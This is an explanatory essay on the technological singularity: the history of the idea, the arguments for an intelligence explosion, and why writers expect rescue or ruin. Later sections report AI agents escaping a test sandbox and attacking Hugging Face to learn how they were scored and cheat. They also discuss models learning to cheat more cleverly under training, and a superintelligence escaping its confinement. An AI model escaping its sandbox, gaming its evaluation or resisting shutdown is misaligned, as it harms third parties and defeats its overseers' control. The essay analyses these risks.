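# Utopian and catastrophic accounts of the technological singularity, and the claim that one decision settles the outcome

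## What is the technological singularity, and what does it mean to say that one decision settles it?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which people can no longer control or foresee technological change. Most people who predict it expect machines to cause it by improving themselves. Some think it will end disease and poverty, while others expect human extinction. A fair number think either could happen, and that one decision around that time will settle which. Writers on the subject have never agreed on a definition, so people who argue about whether the singularity is coming, or whether anyone can steer it, often mean different things by the word.

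The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. Its earliest known use for a turning point in human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. The change seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

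That is the whole remark. Later writers usually credit it to von Neumann, but Ulam does not make clear which of them put it that way. Ulam does not mention thinking machines here or say whether the change would be good or bad. The remark comes straight after a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting off to infinity. Near an essential singularity, which is a more extreme kind, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the region around the point. Both men certainly knew the technical sense, but nobody knows whether they meant it.

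### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the singularity since the 1990s, sorted the later uses of the term into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

One school uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. On this view, technology helps people make more technology, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. In its strong form, the thesis is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so a careful forecaster can predict when inventions will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) explain that Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off. But he argues that a new technology with a steeper curve takes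 over each time, so the sequence as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini trace the idea back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams came to expect that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who made the word "singularity" popular, used it to mean a limit to prediction. Nobody can predict where a chess computer like Deep Blue will move without playing chess at its level. Similarly, the argument goes, nobody can predict what minds more intelligent than any human will do, so nobody can predict the future after they appear. This seems too strong. Someone who could not predict any of Deep Blue's moves could still have safely predicted that it would beat them. If we know what a more capable agent is trying to achieve,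 we can know a fair amount about the result without knowing how the agent will achieve it.

The remaining meaning is an intelligence explosion, an idea from the British statistician I. J. Good. Once machines were good enough at designing machines, their ability would rise rapidly, because each improvement would make the next one come faster. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission triggers more than one other on average.

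Mild versions of these three ideas support one another, but as Yudkowsky points out, the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to forecast the world of 2099. If machines pass human intelligence well before then, the forecaster is claiming to predict what happens beyond Vinge's limit. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace after much faster minds take over the work, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

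The meanings also leave different amounts of room for a decisive choice. If change follows a smooth curve, no particular year stands out, and it is hard to see when a single decision could settle the outcome. If the singularity is a point beyond which we cannot predict the future, people may well face a momentous choice, but they cannot know what they are choosing between. The single-decision idea fits best with an intelligence explosion, because an explosion has a beginning that somebody might trigger, delay or shape.

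### How an intelligence explosion would work

Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work in general would also be better than any human at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than the best one people could design. Since people designed the first machine, its successor would be better than it. The successor would also be a better designer, and the process would repeat.

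The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with premises that one can accept or reject separately:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, then soon after that there will be superintelligence.

Superintelligence here means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. For Chalmers, it must surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The timings are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades.

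Chalmers supports the opening premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The step from human-level AI to something better rests on the fact that people can usually improve their methods of building software. Copying a human brain is an exception, because even a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original. But a learning algorithm that reaches human level can probably be improved further.

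The last premise carries the most weight, and Chalmers is open about what it rests on, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Now suppose instead that returns diminish, in the way Chalmers gives as an example: a gain of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time. The gains never stop, and yet the total never gets more than about 21 percent above the start. Both stories contain machines that improve machines without end, and only one of them contains an explosion. (One can also doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity that takes percentages at all. Chalmers thinks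 the argument survives this, because it can run on any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming.)

A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and within that time speed would pass every finite limit. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out. He claims only that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could go a very long way before it stopped.

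It also matters which abilities would explode. Skill at science plausibly rises along with skill at designing AI. Chalmers is less confident that wisdom or the capacity to be happy would rise too, and an explosion that multiplied scientific power without increasing wisdom would be worrying.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop is the fastest because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, but whether it would be enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion is an open question. The period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence is called takeoff, and guesses about its length range from days to decades.

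AI systems already do some of the research that produces their more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the outside evaluators at METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the relevant evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

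### Maxwell's singular points

The singularity described so far is something that happens to people. An older use of nearly the same word refers to a place where a person, or a pebble, can make an enormous difference. It comes from *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, a talk by the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell in February 1873. Maxwell discussed whether physics favours determinism and did not mention machines.

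Maxwell calls a system stable when a tiny change in its state now makes only a tiny change later. In an unstable system, a tiny change now can make a sizeable difference within a finite time. His examples of instability include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. Each system stores energy that it releases only when it reaches a certain configuration. The push that gets it there may be minute, and its size has no fixed proportion to the effect. Maxwell calls such configurations singular points, and thinks that people reach them too. Occasionally a person stands on a "physical or moral watershed", where an imperceptible step to one side determines which of two valleys they go down.

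This helps to explain why "singularity" can bring to mind both an unstoppable event and a moment of choice. A curve that runs off to infinity suggests a process that no one can halt, while Maxwell's watershed suggests a traveller who needs to step carefully.

Some of Maxwell's account is awkward for anyone who uses the watershed picture to argue for a decisive choice. Prediction fails at singular points because nobody knows the present exactly, so the traveller whose step matters most is also badly placed to know where it leads. The picture also doesn't favour choices over accidents, since frost loosened the rock in Maxwell's example. Maxwell thought singular points take up only a negligible part of a life, but he also thought that higher-ranking existences have more of them. If the same is true of civilisations, we would expect a great many watersheds, and it would take a further argument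 to show that one of them outweighs the others.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who say that one decision will settle how the singularity turns out are usually making three claims at once.

The extreme-outcomes claim is that the singularity will end very well or very badly, and that anything in between is unlikely. Chalmers's list of possibilities includes a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and an end to the human race. The usual term for the bad outcome is existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

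Another claim is that human choice can still affect which outcome occurs. Much of the effort to influence the outcome goes into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. People can also try to influence when developers build such systems and who controls them.

The single-decision claim is the narrower claim that one identifiable choice does most to determine the outcome. People who make it usually also believe in lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can in practice change once it is reached, because a choice that people could reverse the following year would not settle much.

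Suppose a dam above a town is close to bursting. The town will either escape harm or be destroyed, so the extreme-outcomes claim is true. If the road has washed away and no one can reach the dam, the claim about human choice is false, because nothing anyone does can change the result. If the road is open and six hundred people are filling sandbags, human choice matters a great deal, but the single-decision claim is false, because any one of them could go home without changing the result. A single decision settles the outcome only if there is one sluice gate and one keeper with the key.

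If one choice settles the outcome, then human choice affects it, but the outcome need not be extreme. The keeper's decision might settle only whether some cellars flood. Writers on the singularity offer a good deal of evidence that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. This evidence supports the extreme-outcomes claim but does little by itself to support the single-decision claim.

### The view that no choice matters

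The opposite position is that the outcome is inevitable and no choice matters. Few people go that far. More often they say that the singularity itself is bound to arrive, which Fisher and Severini call strong transformationalism. Fisher and Severini find the first published statement of this view in a 1983 article by Vinge, who was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would, and thought the how "not important". Vinge later added a social reason, that the prize for building superintelligent machines first would be so large that people would stop at nothing to win it. Kurzweil goes much further, extending his law of acceleration back to the Big Bang and calling the singularity humanity's "destiny".

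Fisher and Severini contrast this with a weaker version, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which such a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Nobody can guarantee either condition in advance. Chalmers also qualifies his argument, attaching the proviso "absent defeaters" to all three premises. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research after people decide they do not want a singularity.

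Even if the singularity is certain to arrive, that does not mean its outcome is fixed. Vinge's social reason is also a prediction that people will choose to race, and Fisher and Severini observe that belief in inevitability adds to the pressure to do so. A company or government that thinks somebody will build superintelligence regardless of what it does has a reason to try to build it first, and the more of them think this way, the harder it becomes for any of them to stop.

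## How did one predicted event come to be described as both rescue and ruin?

For the most part, the same people described the singularity as both rescue and ruin. I. J. Good mentioned both utopia and extermination in a single sentence in 1959, and many of the best-known writers after him either considered both outcomes or began with one and moved to the other. Those who moved changed their minds about what the machines would do with their power or who would control them, but hardly any changed their minds about how powerful the machines would be.

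### Good moves from survival to extinction

IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron, an early neural network that could learn to recognise simple patterns. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) also predicted an "explosion", after which machines would take over all of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. This might lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

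So the extreme-outcomes claim was there very early, and so was the idea that the outcome turns on the machine's aims. Good didn't explain in this passage how anyone would give a machine an aim, or ask who would be giving it. (The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates IBM's request to 1960 and the first talks on the explosion to 1962. The 1959 text shows that the idea is older.)

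Good also made less extreme predictions. In a 1962 book chapter that Barrat quotes, he expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation, because disease would disappear, and unemployment, because simpler robots would do the work. Both problems were large but would have been familiar to governments at the time. He expected that the machines would then have to advise people on how to solve these problems.

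*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of the paper is about how such a machine might work, based on a theory of the brain. It also contains Good's best-known remark, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat points out that people who quote this usually leave off the end of the sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

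Together, the two sentences imply that only an early and docile machine is safe. If nobody builds the machine soon, people don't survive, and if somebody builds one that isn't docile, they may not survive either. The docility condition is also close to circular, since Good expected to learn from the machine how to control it, and its instructions would be worth having only if it was already willing to help. He also didn't expect a long period of practice on weaker systems, because he thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

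Barrat thinks Good tied human survival to an ultraintelligent machine because he saw the nuclear arms race and other problems piling up faster than people could solve them, and had already seen computing machines help defeat a mortal threat. This explanation is partly guesswork, but Good himself later connected his claim with the Cold War.

In 1998, when Good was in his eighties, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not stop the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings", he wrote of himself. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy years later from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, who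 was probably the only other person who knew of it.

The note is short and "suspects" is a cautious word, so it is too little evidence for a whole late philosophy. But it does give a reason. In 1965 the rivalry between nations was apparently one of the dangers from which the machine would rescue people, and by 1998 he thought that rivalry would prevent them from controlling it. He didn't say that the explosion now looked unlikely, or that the machines would be weaker than he had thought.

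### Vinge's best and worst cases look alike

In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's sentence, including its condition, but didn't think the condition could hold. He objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the paper's abstract, he asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could guide events so that they survived.

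Vernor Vinge gave two answers to the question of whether the singularity could be avoided. The first was that machines might prove unable to match the brain, in which case hardware progress would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably look back on that as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. The second was that competition would defeat any ban on developing such machines.

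The remaining option was guidance, and Vinge considered the obvious methods. K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan an escape for about every half-minute that passed for the jailers. Vinge thought a superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind as well as speed, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at any human insight.

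The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, so people competing with one another would prefer the more dangerous version. This is an empirical guess, and he offered no evidence of how much capability would be lost. If the loss is very small, his argument is much weaker.

Vinge had just argued that the singularity was inevitable, but he added that people would be the ones to start it and so had some freedom to set the "initial conditions". He compared it to an avalanche, which starts with something small however large it becomes, and acknowledged that the right nudge might not be clear. He suggested improving human minds with computers and networks instead of building separate artificial ones. He had hoped to show that this was clearly safer but admitted that he couldn't. Enhanced individuals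 would form "a rather sinister elite", and because evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one.

His worst case included extinction, but he was more frightened by what superhuman minds might do with human-level minds, given how people treat animals. They might keep some as components in larger systems, so single-mindedly devoted to their task that we would now consider them mentally ill.

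In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, nobody mistreats those who stay as they are, and people can live as long as the universe allows. But a mind that stays the same size can't live forever without repeating itself, so it has to grow, and eventually it has little in common with the person it used to be. Minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge concluded that this future fits many of our happiest dreams from one angle and is a lot like the worst case from another.

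Good described two different futures, one with people and one without. Vinge came to think that a single future could be both rescue and ruin, and that the post-singularity world would be too different from ours for "good" and "evil" to apply in the usual way. If he's right, someone could make the decisive choice perfectly and still not know whether it had turned out well.

### Joy reads Kurzweil

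Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was hard to call an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people come close to immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy thought Kurzweil had to be understating the chance of a bad outcome.

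The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation in Kurzweil's book. It describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In one, the machines make their own decisions. People rely on them more and more because their decisions work better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines gain this power without seizing it or being deliberately given it. In the other outcome, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, or look after them well but leave them with the status of domestic animals.

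The book reveals only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but still saw some merit in his reasoning.

He found support for it in the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of humans with the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better bodies and brains eliminated nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would push prices beyond what humans could pay. But taxes on the robots might support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

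Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may be right about how the changes would feel, but his reply doesn't answer Moravec, because people can get used to a process that ends badly.

Joy's argument is about copying more than intelligence. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that can reproduce could become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. None of this requires a machine cleverer than its makers, but Joy did expect the hardware for Kurzweil's and Moravec's robots. He thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal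 computers of 2000, which means about twenty doublings in thirty years. He expected such power to let people redesign the world "for better or worse", and he listed the technologies' promises, including cures for most diseases, alongside their dangers.

Joy wanted people to give up some lines of research. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Both expected the technologies to work, but they disagreed about what people could control.

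Kurzweil's best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in 2005, five years after Joy's essay. In it he predicts that computers will be able to pass for people in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029 and that the singularity will arrive by 2045. According to *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil made the idea more appealing in a 2024 sequel by replacing a machine takeover with a merger of humans and machines. But Joy had read about such a merger in 1998, and it was part of what alarmed him.

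### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

By 2005 the two descriptions were familiar enough that Joel Garreau, a *Washington Post* journalist, named them Heaven and Hell in his book *Radical Evolution*. The book is organised around several scenarios, and Garreau attached a person to each of the main three. According to the reviewer for Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, Kurzweil represents Heaven, in which people conquer disease and poverty more or less without anyone directing the process. Joy represents Hell, in which disasters destroy large parts of humanity or of the living world. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, represents the third scenario, Prevail, in which ordinary people muddle through and choose their futures effectively. Lanier often points out that faster hardware doesn't necessarily make software more useful.

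The reviewer fairly complains that Garreau didn't separate the scenarios carefully. Garreau's Hell scenario includes both Joy, who feared that people would die, and the bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared that mastery of nature would erode human dignity. Kass could have been describing Kurzweil's Heaven. Even if Kurzweil and Kass agreed on every fact about a future in which nobody ages and hardly anyone remains recognisably human, Kurzweil would consider it a triumph and Kass a loss.

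In Garreau's scheme, the extreme outcomes do not depend on a decisive choice, a point later writers often missed. A column in Communications of the ACM describes the curve in Hell as the mirror image of the one in Heaven and calls both scenarios technodeterministic, meaning that technology shapes history and people mostly receive the results. A young person can do little in either to shape her generation's future. Choice matters in Prevail, which the column distinguishes from a midpoint between the other two, and it is spread across enormous numbers of people cooperating from the bottom up. The column's examples are eBay, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, though few people would now cite them as straightforward evidence that connecting more people leads to better outcomes.

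### Yudkowsky changes one premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of view is the best documented, because he argued in public from his teens onwards. In November 1996, his mailing-list announcement *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) advertised an essay that included an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He later reconstructed the argument behind this. As Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, tells it, he began by admitting that he didn't know whether life had any meaning. Let *p* be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, every outcome has the same value, so nothing is gained or lost by building a superintelligence. The expected advantage of building one is then

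*p* × (advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever *p* is, so he could reason as though life had meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning was, but a superintelligence could presumably do it, so he concluded that people should build one. If somebody objected that it might wipe out humanity, he thought that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong and the objection had no force.

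The cancelling step is sound by itself, but the argument fails because it leaves out the case where some things really are right and the machine, which may even know what they are, does something else. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it.

A message from Yudkowsky (1998) preserves a December 1998 exchange in which Nick Bostrom made almost exactly this objection to him. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise what is good but might still not act on it. He proposed building superintelligences with strong moral drives and a high value on human survival, and taking as many precautions as time allowed.

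Yudkowsky called imposing fixed values on an AI exactly the wrong approach. Programmers might choose the wrong values or install conflicting ones. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for an unimaginable length of time while forbidding them to change, even to relieve their own boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers instead of starting with a fixed set. He put the chance that imposed values could lead to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination at 1 percent, then lowered it to 0.01 percent because people would need the same constraints imposed on their own minds as they became more intelligent.

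Yudkowsky's fear that people would specify values badly, and that the error would grow, became a central concern of alignment research, but he used it as a reason not to try specifying them. He was also less certain than he later remembered. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls thinking that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality", but in 1998 he wrote that he hoped and prayed the machine would converge on the right answers, and that he saw no way of finding out without trying.

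Yudkowsky (1999) gave another reason for hurrying in *The Plan to Singularity*. He expected nanotechnology to be the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI to be the best way of preventing that. His target date for a self-improving AI was 2010, and preferably 2005. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the singularity for good. Like Good's opening sentence of 1965, but with a different threat, his account presents AI as the rescue from a danger that comes from elsewhere, and delay as deadly.

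By June 2001, AI itself had also become a possible source of ruin. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out to design an AI that would reliably benefit people and not harm them. He wrote that success could bring arbitrarily large benefits and failure arbitrarily large harms. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail if the AI improved far past the human level.

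On paper, that fully describes the event as both rescue and ruin. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) admits that he didn't feel the danger of ruin at the time. He compares himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He finally looked back at his 1997 proposals in late 2002 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. He decided to stop and say that he didn't yet know how to build such a machine safely.

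Yudkowsky most recently stated his position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with methods at all like the current ones, everyone on Earth will die. They think people can still prevent this, and want them to.

Yudkowsky still thinks superintelligence could be wonderful. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, he and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They address the argument that delay would mean more deaths, because a superintelligence might cure cancer and ageing, and answer that an unaligned one would kill the same people it was supposed to save.

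Yudkowsky stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good, but he still believes that intelligence is the most powerful thing there is. He says he still sees it as "the lever that lifts worlds", although he has dropped some of the wilder ideas around it, such as that a superintelligence would surely get past the speed of light. His advice reversed once he no longer assumed the machine would be good. In 1998 he told Bostrom that delay could only make things worse. The case for haste does look good if a wise and good machine is on its way and nanotechnology might arrive before it, but the same haste is suicidal if the machine will be just as powerful and not good.

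### The pairing becomes standard

By the 2010s, this double description had spread beyond mailing lists and science fiction. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version in October 2016, at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. He said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that we did not yet know which. The benefits he mentioned included ending disease and poverty and repairing some of the damage industry had done to nature. Among the dangers were autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and machines whose will might conflict with ours.

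The heads of the companies building these systems have predicted both rescue and ruin. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that takeoff had already begun and that he expected it to feel manageable, because people quickly get used to each new wonder. (Hillis had told Joy much the same thing over dinner.) Altman added the conditions that developers should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it.

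Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, covered rescue and ruin in separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thought it might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked what a national security adviser should make of the same country suddenly appearing. The geniuses might have hostile aims, or somebody might use them to build weapons or seize power, and even a peaceful country of geniuses could wreck the job market. Amodei hadn't changed his mind between the two essays, having explained in 2024 that he usually talked about risks because they stood between people and the good future.

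### The same machine with different aims or owners

In Amodei's imaginary country, nobody could have the cures without the capacity for harm, because both come from the same millions of tireless experts. The benefit and the danger also share a source in Good's intelligence explosion and in the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky wanted in 1999 and fears now. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore can't settle whether rescue or ruin is the right description. It makes the rescue look more achievable and the ruin more likely, which may be why hopeful and frightened people often cite the same charts.

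The accounts differ over one of two further assumptions. The first is about the machine's aims. Good in 1959 and Yudkowsky after 2001 thought the outcome depended on whether the machine would try to do what is good for people. The second is about who controls the machine. Kaczynski, Hawking and Altman worried that even if it does exactly what its owner tells it to, the owner may be a small group that no longer needs everyone else. Good's note of 1998 connects the two, since he thought competition between nations would let the machines take over.

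Progress on one of these problems may not help with the other. A method that made machines perfectly obedient would meet Good's condition that the machine be docile, but it would also give the elite in Kaczynski's second case what they needed.

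## Why would the outcome be extreme rather than something in between?

The claim that the outcome would be extreme has two parts. The first is that superintelligence could lead to futures much better or much worse than anything people have known. The second is that the futures in between are unlikely. Most of the arguments support the first part better than the second.

Both the catastrophic and the utopian accounts leave little reason to save for retirement, because a pension is useful only if people live to old age and still need money. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that Nate Soares stopped paying into his pension about ten years ago and puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 50 percent. Elon Musk has also suggested that people may not need retirement savings in ten or twenty years, but his reason is that AI and robots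 will make goods so abundant that money may stop mattering.

### Power that works in both directions

The simplest argument is that the same technology can bring both benefit and danger, and the more it can do, the further apart its best and worst uses are. Bostrom gives a biological example in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Advances in biotechnology could bring better vaccines and antiviral drugs, but they might also let somebody design a virus that spreads as easily as influenza and is as lethal as HIV.

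Greater power widens the range of possible outcomes, but the extremes may still be unlikely. A more powerful car makes faster journeys and worse crashes possible, but most journeys in it are still ordinary. To expect extreme outcomes, we also need a reason to think that nothing will check the power once somebody starts to misuse it.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman podcast that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. He says an AI that tries to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he's right, we should expect a long and expensive contest between attack and defence, which is neither utopia nor catastrophe. But spam filters got better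 because early spam did little harm, and people might not get the same chance to learn from an engineered virus.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of the podcast's guests into their premises. It compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will gain new capabilities and whether people could recover from its failures. The disagreement about recovery matters here because a failure that people recover from is one of the in-between outcomes.

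Benefits and harms can also arrive together and fall on different people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought five of these, including inequality and unemployment, were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. If AI cured most diseases but the people it had put out of work couldn't afford the cures, an economist adding up the benefits and harms might place the outcome somewhere in the middle, though few people would describe their own lives that way.

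### Intelligence does not supply the aims

Another argument is that powerful machines will probably misuse their power unless people take great care over the machines' goals. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explains the two claims this argument combines, both from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Someone as intelligent as Einstein could without contradiction want above all to count the blades of grass in a yard. The young Yudkowsky denied this when he assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide variety of final ones. They include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. For example, a machine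 that counts grass can't count any if somebody switches it off, and it could count faster with more computers.

Together, the two theses imply that a very capable system with almost any aim would have a reason to compete with people for things they need. Soares thinks such a system might, without malice, treat people as obstacles if they tried to shut it down, and might reshape the planet for its own purposes until humans could no longer live there.

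An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about intermediate goals. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mostly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, since breaking into a company was useful for getting a high score.

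Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But Christiano and Wiblin (2026) acknowledge in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The outcome was also in between, since people discovered the attack and survived it.

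The orthogonality thesis is a weak argument for disaster mainly because it concerns only which minds are possible. It allows for a kind superintelligence as much as a murderous one, and engineers don't pick minds at random from everything possible. We need a separate reason to expect that developers will fail to give an AI the aims they intend. Christiano's reason is that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. This is good evidence that developers fail in this way, but much weaker evidence about how far a superintelligence's aims would be from the intended ones, or how much harm a small error would do.

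### How close a miss could still be fatal

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined an AI told to keep people "safe and happy". It might seal everyone in concrete coffins and attach them to heroin drips, a result nothing like what people want even though the instruction is close to it.

An AI that cared about people almost as much as about its own project could still leave them with nothing. Suppose it can divide a fixed amount of resources between its project and the things people need, and it values each unit at 51 if it goes to the project and 49 if it goes to people. If those values stay the same however much each side already has, moving a unit from people to the project always gains 2. The AI's best plan is then to give everything to the project, and people get nothing, just as they would if the AI didn't care about them at all.

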